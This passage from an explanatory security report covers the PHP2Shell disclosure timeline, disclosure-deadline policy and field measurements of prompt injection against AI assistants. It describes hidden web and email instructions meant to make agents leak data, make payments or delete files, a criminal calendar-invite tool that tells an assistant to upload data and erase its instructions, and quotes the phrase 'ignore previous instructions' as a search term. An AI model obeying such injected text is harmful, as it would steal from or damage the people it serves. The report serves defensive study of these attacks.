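The leak also helped some defenders. CrowdSec, which makes firewall software, used the leaked details to write a blocking rule and released it almost four hours before PHP's fix (CrowdSec, *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). Companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig.

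### When the attacks began

Reports date the first exploitation attempt to either 17 or 20 October. Amazon saw attempts from 17 October onwards (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) mentions a single attempt that day, four days before the patches. Mass activity began only after PHP released the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

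The later date comes from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks, and one received a suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the CVE numbers leaked. OffSeq has less confidence in this request than in later ones because it lacked a field characteristic of the attack. The decoys had received no requests with that field in the previous six weeks, and the first one arrived on 21 October, after the patch.

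The two dates are compatible because Amazon and OffSeq were watching different servers. The earliest reported attempt was on 17 October, and OffSeq's decoys first recorded something similar on 20 October. Amazon's date matters more for judging the embargo because it falls before the public leak. Someone may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from a person who had been told about it in confidence, but the public evidence does not show which.

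### When an attack succeeded

Reports about successful break-ins conflict mainly because they describe different days. As of 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Sophos reported a successful break-in but retracted the report that evening. On 23 October, dozens of experts told Greig that every attempt so far had failed.

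Most of the exploit code in circulation worked only in artificial conditions. Ordinary servers use address space layout randomisation, which places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory, so attacks that depend on knowing a location usually fail. VulnCheck had found a way around this protection but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could bypass it.

CrowdSec's figures also suggest that most attackers were only testing. Between 21 and 25 October, 1,187 internet addresses sent matching requests to servers running its software. Half sent only one request in those five days, although the known techniques need several, and only 24 sent ten or more to the same server. In one five-hour period, 405 new addresses appeared. Of these, 72% had recently attacked a different flaw, so they were probably part of an existing network of machines that someone had switched to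 a new target.

The first well-documented successful attack came on 28 October. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, had set up servers that really were vulnerable, and an attacker ran commands on one at 05:14 UTC (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, GreyNoise, 2026). The same address succeeded again 88 minutes later. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported the same day that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

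| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 17 October | Amazon's earliest recorded attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin to circulate |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's first suspicious request |
| 21 October, before 08:00 | Chainguard publishes images with the fix |
| 21 October, 10:13 | CrowdSec releases a blocking rule |
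| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker takes control of a GreyNoise test server |

Earlier successes could have gone unnoticed. OffSeq's decoys imitate a server without running the vulnerable code, so an attack on them cannot succeed, and CrowdSec's data cover requests that its firewall blocked. Google's John Hultquist warned on 23 October that limited exploitation might already have begun. Marcus Hutchins, of the security firm Expel, said companies were using "exploitation" for both targeted attacks by capable groups and mass attempts with code that doesn't work. The evidence is fairly consistent once those two meanings are separated. A few attackers broke in, and by late October nobody had reported successful mass exploitation.

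The embargo therefore helped a good deal despite its untidy end, because if the details had leaked in August, there would have been no patch to release. But it could not get the patch installed. On 22 October, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones, though some of the 41 million may have had a distributor's fix that kept the old version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. InfoQ describes operators who spent release day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the right package.

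### From a patch to an attack

An attacker who has a patch must work out which mistake it corrects, then find an input that triggers that mistake on unpatched servers. This used to take specialists days or weeks. AI models have made the work so fast that Silvanovich now recommends assuming no delay between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw, while conceding that this assumption doesn't perfectly match what attackers do.

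The security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws in WordPress, the website software, that together let a stranger take over a site. It published them on 17 July 2026. Exploits were public within hours and attacks followed within days, according to Tenable, even though WordPress forced automatic updates on the affected sites it supported. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes attackers installing hidden programs that let them return to the servers later.

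Attackers took longer to exploit PHP2Shell, probably because memory flaws are harder to exploit reliably. The first break-in that GreyNoise recorded came six days and 15 hours after the patch. Maintainers cannot count on having that long, because the delay depends on the flaw and on how hard attackers try.

Project Zero and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions about secrecy after a patch. Project Zero used to withhold details for up to 30 days so that users could update. Silvanovich argues that this delay no longer means much and may give users a false sense of security. Anthropic still waits after a patch to publish full technical details, though it has shortened the wait from 45 days to 30. This delay won't stop an attacker who has the patch and a strong model. It may still slow down people who rely on others' finished exploits, who seem to have sent much of the traffic against PHP.

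### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a general process, based on the PHP response, for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the process's five stages.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, write and test a fix, and use AI models to look for variants and ways around it |
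| 2 | Organisations that need a head start | Adapt the fix for older versions, test mitigations and write firewall rules |
| 3 | Governments | Receive notice from the responders; for PHP this included the White House, CISA and partners abroad |
| 4 | More distributors, hosting companies and operators | Prepare for release once the fix and the publication plan are settled |
| 5 | Everyone affected | Install the patch, with published guidance and continuing help |

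Maintainers decide which organisations learn of a flaw before the public does. OpenAI suggests that they consider how many others an organisation protects or what protective role it plays, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and each should receive only what its job requires. For example, a company that searches for intruders might get the traces an attack leaves in network logs, while a firewall vendor might need a working exploit to test its rules.

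The group would reconsider its timetable if someone exploited the flaw in the wild, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed the flaw, or if the repair stalled so long that users faced growing risk. None of these events ends the embargo automatically. After the PHP leak, for example, the maintainers decided that distributors still needed most of a day.

Each new participant makes a leak more likely. If each organisation that knows about a flaw has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and about 39% with 50. OpenAI's staged approach reduces this risk by bringing in most participants late, when a leak does less damage. But Calif and Chainguard, the two organisations whose early publications the Foundation criticised, both had good reasons to know about the flaws, and OpenAI's criteria would probably not have excluded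 either one.

The plan sets no length for embargoes. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators for advice on that, and on how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. It has also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch machines that they own or have permission to manage but can no longer log in to. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, is similarly open-ended. OpenAI keeps its reports private by default and usually publishes them only with the vendor's consent.

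### The new deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic prefer fixed dates, and both announced shorter ones in November 2026.

| Team | Reports covered | Publication after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Policy from 13 November 2026 | 90 days |
| Project Zero | Policy from 2 February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero | Policy from 3 January 2028 | 30 days |
| Anthropic | High or critical severity, reported from 1 January 2027 | 30 days |
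| Anthropic | All other severities, reported from 1 January 2027 | 45 days |

Like the seven-day rules, these deadlines cover only flaws that the two teams report to others, not flaws that outsiders report in Gemini or Claude.

Project Zero will publish on the due date whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. It has dropped its grace period, and disputes over whether a fix is complete will no longer affect the date. The remaining exceptions are for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws that someone else has made public, and vendors who ask for earlier publication. Project Zero may also make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

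Under the old policy, a vendor that fixed a flaw on day 10 could expect the details to appear about 30 days later. Now they appear on day 90, so its users have 80 days to update. A vendor that takes until day 89 gives its users one day. The new rule therefore rewards a quick fix, to the extent that attackers cannot learn everything from the patch.

Anthropic allows more discretion. It will negotiate the deadline for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. If a maintainer does not answer, it aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. Anthropic admits that some serious flaws have passed its previous 90-day deadline without being published, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

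PHP released the patch 71 days after Calif's first report. That would have met a 90-day deadline but missed a 60-day one by 11 days. With a 30-day deadline, the details would have become public on 10 September, almost six weeks before the patch.

### How fast a secret decays

The argument for shorter deadlines is that attackers may rediscover the flaw. In a simple model, they find a given flaw at a constant rate *r* per day, so the chance that they have found it after *T* days is 1 − exp(−*rT*). The rates in this table are illustrative.

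| Daily rate | Found within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| 1% | 26% | 36% | 45% | 59% |
| 5% | 78% | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If attackers have a 0.2% chance of finding a flaw each day, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk that they find it before the embargo ends by about ten percentage points. If the daily chance is 1%, the risk falls by about 33 points. At 5%, attackers will probably find the flaw even within 30 days, so users need some other protection while they wait for a fix.

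Nobody has published a measured rate for AI-assisted attackers, so it is unclear which row is closest. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP Foundation's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, impossible to reproduce or duplicates. Only the duplicates would show rediscovery, and the Foundation does not count them separately.

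PHP2Shell gives a rough indication of how quickly others find the same flaw. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, and Wiz followed 13 days later. Reports this close together would be very unlikely if the daily rate for each new finder were 0.2%. But all three teams were well funded and examining PHP at the same time, two of them in the same programme, and people are discussing the case partly because so many found the flaws. Attackers may have weaker models or may be looking elsewhere.

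The rate is also unlikely to be constant. OffSeq lists affected versions back to PHP 5.4.0, which came out in 2012. At 0.2% a day, a flaw would have less than one chance in 30,000 of staying hidden for that long. Either the rate was far lower for most of those years, or somebody found the flaw and kept it secret. The rate probably rises sharply whenever a better model comes out, and again when people hear rumours about where to look. A vendor that keeps a flaw secret through a major model release therefore takes a greater risk than the formula suggests.

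Finders could measure rediscovery by recording how long it takes for someone else to report each flaw they have reported. These records would cover only people who report flaws, not attackers who use them, but they would still be much better evidence than the impressions the new deadlines are now based on.

### What vendors object to

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports the most flaws to. They worried most that an immediate change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Silvanovich accepts this concern, so the deadline falls in steps over 14 months.

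The strength of the objection depends on the rediscovery rate. Suppose a vendor with no deadline takes 70 days to fix a flaw, roughly as PHP did, and attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each day. On average, they will have the flaw for about 20 days before the fix. If a 30-day deadline gets the vendor to finish on time, that average falls to 4 days. If the vendor misses the deadline and the finder publishes anyway, it rises to 44 days. The deadline reduces the average only if vendors meet it in more than about 61% of such cases.

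If the chance of an attacker finding the flaw is 0.2% a day, vendors would have to meet a 30-day deadline in more than 90% of cases for it to protect users better than a 90-day one, because the flaw would probably have stayed secret anyway. Vendors nearly always met Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but it is unclear how many can manage 30 days. The calculation also treats one attacker finding a flaw as equal to many reading about it, but it leaves out the users who would protect themselves after a public warning.

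Vendors also worried that they might fix flaws with a deadline before more serious ones without, and that some vendors might stop trying if they thought the deadline impossible. Silvanovich hopes that a demanding but realistic schedule will push vendors to speed up all their repairs. That answers the second concern better than the first. A vendor with too few engineers will still have to choose which flaws to fix first, and a date on which a flaw's details become public is a strong reason to choose that one.

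PHP's history supports both sides. The team had good reasons to be careful, because a hasty change to memory handling could have broken a large share of the web. But without a deadline or a proven attack, it had failed to settle on a fix since 2024. After Calif demonstrated an attack, the team finished the fix in ten weeks. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore speed up the repair by demonstrating an attack, as well as by setting a deadline.

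### The load on maintainers

Deadlines are getting shorter while maintainers receive many more reports. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. In the first week of OpenAI's programme, engineers found hundreds of bugs and filed 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers have to separate the real flaws from reports that merely sound plausible.

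OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which an automated system confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote a patch for each. Each flaw let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A well-funded attacker with a comparable model could afford the same search and would not need the patches.

AI can also help with the repair workload. Anthropic sends a patch or mitigation with its reports where possible, and offers some maintainers free access to its models. The PHP team uses AI to check reports and group those with a common cause, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. The Foundation says the response would have been impossible without money to pay several people full time, and they ended up working through weekends. A project with one volunteer could receive an equally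 serious report and have the same 30 days.

Anthropic also agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch of findings. The deadline for each flaw starts only when Anthropic reports it, but attackers can find the flaw at any time. If a finding waits 60 days in a queue and the maintainer then takes 30 days to fix it, the flaw has to stay secret for 90 days, as under the old rule. For software with many flaws, hiring more people to review and test fixes may reduce the risk more than another cut to the deadline.

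### Which parts of an AI product this covers

An AI product contains a lot of ordinary code, and all of this reasoning applies to it. If an assistant's server fails to check who owns a conversation, or its editor extension mishandles a file, someone else may soon use a model to find the same bug. The vendor can fix either bug, so a short deadline is reasonable, though attackers could study only the extension's patch.

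The reasoning also applies to a specific route by which a misled model does harm. In EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft could close the route through Teams, and someone else could have found it before Microsoft did so. A deadline would therefore have pressed Microsoft to make a specific fix sooner.

It does not apply to a model's general tendency to follow injected instructions, or to a jailbreak that works in many different wordings. No patch is coming for these, so *T* has no end, and even at 0.2% a day the chance of rediscovery passes 50% within a year. Publishing on day 30 would not make a vendor finish a repair that nobody knows how to make. A deadline can still be useful if it applies to something the vendor can deliver, such as a limit on the assistant's tools or a warning to deployers.

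## Field measurements of which disclosed AI product flaws are exploited

Attackers appear to exploit only a small share of disclosed software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed stable as the total has grown. The number of new CVEs in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, when VulnCheck counted 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. If the share was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400.

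The percentage of disclosed flaws that are exploited is only a rough measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, counted 57,883 new CVEs and 674 new listings in the first eight months of 2026. Dividing listings by CVEs gives 1.2%, but the site's makers advise against doing this. Listings are dated by when a catalogue first included the flaw, which may be long after the attacks began. The number of CVEs has also grown partly because more organisations can now issue them.

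The 1.4% is also an average over flaws with very different chances of being exploited. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis of real attacks, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that exploitation concentrates in a small, high-impact group of CVEs. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a server from the internet is therefore much more likely to attract attackers than the average flaw.

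### The lack of a comparable figure for AI products

Nobody appears to have published what percentage of disclosed AI product flaws attackers have exploited. To calculate it, researchers would need a list of disclosed flaws and a count of the ones exploited. The available sources provide parts of the list or parts of the count.

The most useful list of disclosed flaws is in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), which analyses about a year of GitHub security advisories that mention language-model components, 295 in total. The list doesn't record which flaws attackers used. The researchers found the advisories by keyword, so they may have missed some relevant ones and included others only loosely connected to AI. The list also leaves out flaws that vendors announced elsewhere, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

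At the 1.4% baseline, attackers would have exploited about four of the 295 flaws. With so few expected, chance alone would usually produce anything from one to eight. So even a perfect count of attacks on these flaws could show only a large difference from ordinary software.

The AI Vulnerability Database, an older register, is smaller still. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 public vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and notes that it does not currently cover deployed systems.

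*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports another VulnCheck finding, about flaws that people discovered with the help of AI. Such flaws, like PHP2Shell, can be in any kind of software, so the 1% doesn't measure how often attackers exploit AI assistants.

A single exploitation rate for AI products would also combine very different kinds of flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares flaws that involve the language model with other flaws in language-model software. Most flaws in this software were conventional. The flaws that involved the model had higher severity scores, with 51.2% rated critical, but these scores do not measure how often attackers use a flaw. Evidence about attacks is much better for the conventional flaws.

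### Conventional bugs in AI frameworks

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue when the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and users have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Failed attacks count as exploitation, even against decoys, but researchers' demonstrations and scans that only look for vulnerable servers do not.

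Flaws in AI frameworks, the programs developers use to build and run AI systems, can meet all three conditions. CISA has listed at least two flaws in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen. The first, CVE-2025-3248, was in a feature that checked whether a user's code was valid. The feature ran parts of the code during the check and did not require a password, so a stranger could run commands on the server. CISA listed this flaw on 5 May 2025, about a month after a fixed version came out.

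The second, CVE-2026-33017, let strangers run code through a feature for publicly shared applications. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attacks about 20 hours after the advisory of 17 March 2026, when no working exploit was public. The attackers apparently worked out the method from the advisory, then searched for passwords and access keys. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March, so a deployer who waited for that listing would have responded about a week after the attacks began.

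Attackers move about as quickly against ordinary software. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes that figure from the security firm Rapid7. VulnCheck set up decoys running OpenEMR, a medical records program. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports attacks on five of the program's flaws within 24 hours of their receiving CVEs. The attackers did not need to mislead a model in Langflow either, so deployers can treat a bug like this like one in any other program exposed to the internet.

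The OpenEMR case also shows that a flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it, even in widely used software. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR. Over 23 days, VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, and attackers fully compromised some of the decoys. By 4 December 2026, VulnCheck had added all eight flaws to its own catalogue, but none was in CISA's.

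Anyscale's Ray software spreads AI training and other heavy computation over many machines. Anyone who could reach its interface for submitting jobs could make it run their code without a password. Researchers reported this in 2023, and it received the identifier CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, because Ray is designed to run the code people submit and users were supposed to keep it inside a controlled network.

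In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using exposed Ray servers to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. It reported another campaign in November 2025. Some security scanners did not flag the CVE because it was disputed, so deployers who relied on those scanners may not have known they were exposed.

Anyscale was right that Ray worked as designed, but many users had put it on the open internet anyway. A count limited to flaws that vendors accept would leave Ray out, even though two campaigns are known to have exploited it. Such a count could also miss prompt injection, since several vendors in the survey by Piao and colleagues excluded AI flaws as expected behaviour.

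### Prompt injection on web pages

Researchers studying real prompt injections have mostly searched web pages for the injected text, because outsiders can't see what happens inside someone else's assistant. Their studies therefore count attempts, many of which were not meant to harm anyone.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports the largest published count of prompt injections on web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They grouped similar matches and reviewed them to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless text. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

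They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. The table shows the apparent purposes of these injections, some of which had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
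| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The websites' own operators wrote 78.4% of the injections, often to interfere with programs that copy their pages. Only 13 of the 15,387 were designed to extract data. Nine targeted a model's system prompt and four targeted secrets, so hardly any were aimed at the kind of information that EchoLeak could have exposed. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

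Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the affected pages, which were supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Commercial models such as GPT complied in five of 800 runs. In six runs, a model recognised the injection but still followed it.

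Together, these results suggest that an assistant summarising random pages would find and obey an injection roughly once in eight million pages, usually with harmless results. But people don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can send a link to a particular victim. The models in the test also had no tools, so the experiment could not measure theft or payments.

In April 2026, Google published results from a search of the same public archive, which captures two to three billion pages each month. Google looked for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, and many of these seemed to be experiments by individual website owners.

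Google did not find significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that attackers had not yet adopted them on a large scale. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages for either month, and if the numbers were small, a few websites could account for the increase.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied web pages that the company's products had encountered. *Fooling AI Agents* describes 12 cases in detail. One page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Others were designed to make agents buy running shoes, send $5,000 to a payment account or delete a database.

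Unit 42 classed 28.6% of all its detections as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 9.5% as attempts to get past AI moderation. It does not give the number of cases, so 14.2% could be a few pages or several hundred. Unit 42 describes prompt injection as "actively weaponized", but it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed advertising reviewer.

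*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security company Zscaler also found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This goal is clearly criminal, so the low sophistication that Google saw does not mean that every author was joking. The finding does not show that any agent made a payment.

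All these searches have similar gaps. The public archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and cannot show text that a website sends only to AI agents. Searches for known phrases also miss unusual wording and other languages. Above all, the public web is a poor place to look for an attack aimed at one company, because the attacker can email the company directly.

### Prompt injection in emails and on criminal forums

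Email studies come closer to EchoLeak's route, but the injections they find often have a different target. Scholten and Filar (2026) work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, they report that almost all the prompt injections their company sees are attempts to make AI security tools judge a malicious email harmless. If the injection works, an ordinary phishing email reaches a person, who may enter a password on a fake page.

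Phishing emails have also begun to target AI assistants. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Five days later, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes, described phishing aimed at assistants. Such emails are evidence of what the senders want, but someone would have to examine what an assistant did after reading one to learn whether it obeyed.

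Counting suspicious emails without reading them can greatly overstate how much prompt injection is happening. Microsoft's security team built a search for instructions hidden in invisible characters, which a model can still read. Matches rose from roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), the cause was ordinary phishing. The senders had put the invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them.

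Criminal forums provide earlier signs of interest. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools for sale that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. One tool produces a meeting invitation that can appear in the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it. The invitation contains instructions for an AI assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

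These advertisements show that some criminals expect to find buyers, but sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would follow the text in one sample PDF, because of where the seller had put it. The company had not yet seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. Proofpoint's Yaniv Miron also spoke conditionally, telling Cybersecurity Dive what an attacker could do if an agent followed such text.

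None of these studies confirms a theft from an AI assistant, but most could not have detected one. They examined what attackers wrote or offered for sale, whereas a theft would leave traces in the vendor's or victim's records.

### Why a count can miss attacks

Flaws in hosted assistants may not qualify for CISA's catalogue even when attackers have certainly used them. The flaw that Guan found in three companies' coding agents had no CVE, so CISA could not have listed it. EchoLeak had one, but customers had nothing to install, so it might not have met the third condition if an attacker had used it. Both conditions make sense for a list of what organisations should patch, but they make the catalogue a poor source for measuring attacks on hosted products.

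The catalogue counts flaws, so it can also miss incidents with many victims. The Drift attacker, for example, used stolen tokens, so the theft may not be counted as an exploited vulnerability.

For most hosted assistants, only the vendor has the records that could confirm an attack. VulnCheck can run a vulnerable copy of OpenEMR and watch attackers break in, but outsiders cannot run a copy of Copilot. A deployer could plant a document containing a fake password and watch for attempts to use it. This would reveal some thefts from that deployer, but not which program leaked the document.

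The records may also be hard to interpret. An assistant that follows an injected instruction might open a file, write a summary and request an image, as it does every day for legitimate users. To recognise the attack, staff need to connect those actions to the text that caused them, but that text may be gone. Khodayari and colleagues rechecked 4,608 injections embedded in page elements such as paragraphs and links after about three months, and found that 1,583 had disappeared.

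Missed attacks can badly distort the measured exploitation rate. Suppose researchers disclose 100 flaws in AI products and attackers exploit five of them, once each. If each attack has a 20% chance of being noticed, observers would detect one exploited flaw on average (5 × 0.2). They would then report a rate of 1%, slightly below the 1.4% baseline, although the true rate of 5% is more than three times that baseline.

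| Chance of noticing each attack | Exploited flaws seen, on average | Chance of seeing none of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 20% | 1 | 33% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 77% |

At a 20% detection rate, observers have a one in three chance of seeing nothing. One known case could also fit a wide range of true totals. If attackers had exploited 21 of the 100 flaws, observers would still have about a 6% chance of noticing no more than one.

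Widespread attacks on a flaw are much harder to miss than a few careful ones. If each of ten attacks has an independent 20% chance of being noticed, the chance that someone notices at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But attacks on the same hosted product are not really independent, because a vendor that doesn't record the relevant activity may miss them all.

The baseline for ordinary software also omits attacks that nobody noticed. Comparing it with AI products is fair only if attacks on both are about equally likely to be noticed, and decoys and public CVEs probably make attacks on ordinary software easier to notice. Vendors could reduce this difference by publishing what they searched and what they found after each serious flaw in a hosted assistant.

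### Why a count can exaggerate

The number of published attacks is a poor guide to what criminals are doing, because security companies benefit from alarming demonstrations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams published ways to attack AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team showed that another browser extension could forge a user's click in six lines of code and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email. The demonstration gave Anthropic a specific problem to fix, but it is not evidence that criminals were using the method.

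A large number of demonstrations also makes the exploited share harder to interpret. Suppose that 100 flaws are disclosed, five are exploited, and half of the 100 work only in artificial conditions that no customer has. The exploited share is then 5% of all disclosures but 10% of the flaws that work in real conditions. The overall share can therefore be low partly because researchers publish many attacks that are of little use to criminals.

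Some published exploits contain no attack. Between January and mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's staff reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason they reject a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code, and that fake AI-generated exploits for prominent flaws are common. Counting these repositories would greatly overstate the number of methods available to attackers.

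Phrase searches can produce the same kind of error. Google found that most of its initial matches came from harmless material, such as articles teaching about prompt injection. Unit 42's article begins with a directive to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, so a careless search for instructions to AI agents could count the article itself.

When exploitation is rare, a published count can consist mostly of false reports and still be too low. In the example above, observers notice an average of one of the five exploited flaws. If they also wrongly report attacks on 2% of the other 95, they add an average of 1.9 false cases. About two-thirds of the 2.9 attacks they report would then be false, and the total would still be below the true number of five.

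Vendors have the opposite incentive to security companies, because they benefit from saying that no customer was affected. General statements from either side are weaker evidence than a log entry, a victim who lost money or a stolen password that someone later used.

### Easier routes or unseen attacks

There are many more demonstrations of data theft through AI assistants than confirmed cases. Proofpoint speculates that this is because criminals have easier ways to steal. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paubox, and a criminal who can trick people on that scale has little need to spend months studying Copilot. Google observes that prompt injection used to be difficult and that compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions reliably.

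The field studies fit this explanation fairly well. If prompt injection were already a profitable way to steal data, Google would probably have found more copies of the published methods, and criminals would be selling proven tools rather than experimental ones. Most of the injections Sublime sees help ordinary phishing get past a filter, so criminals seem to be adding prompt injection to a method that already works.

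The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. EchoLeak could have made Copilot leave the malicious email out of its sources, and the calendar tool that Proofpoint found instructs the assistant to delete the evidence. When an injection gets a phishing email past an AI filter, the victim will probably report a stolen password without learning that a model was involved. The company may then record the incident as phishing, so the statistics can omit even a successful and costly prompt injection.

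This second explanation is weaker for some kinds of attack than for others. If assistants were regularly making payments to criminals, many victims would notice the missing money and complain to their bank or the vendor. The shortage of such complaints is some evidence that these attacks rarely succeed. But a company whose documents are copied still has the originals, so it may not learn of the theft for years, if ever.

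Both explanations can be right, for different attackers. The lack of mass theft through assistants is probably due to easier routes, since a large campaign would be difficult to hide from every vendor and victim. That explanation is much weaker for a spy who wants one company's plans, has months to prepare and values secrecy more than speed. The field studies would probably miss such a spy because they searched public pages, bulk email and advertisements for criminal tools.

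The balance may also change quickly. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because an assistant that can pay bills and send files is a more valuable target than one that only summarises pages, and because criminals can use AI to prepare attacks more cheaply. Google's scans covered pages up to February 2026, and the main archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched dates from October 2025, so neither study can show whether criminals have since begun to use the tools that Proofpoint found for sale.
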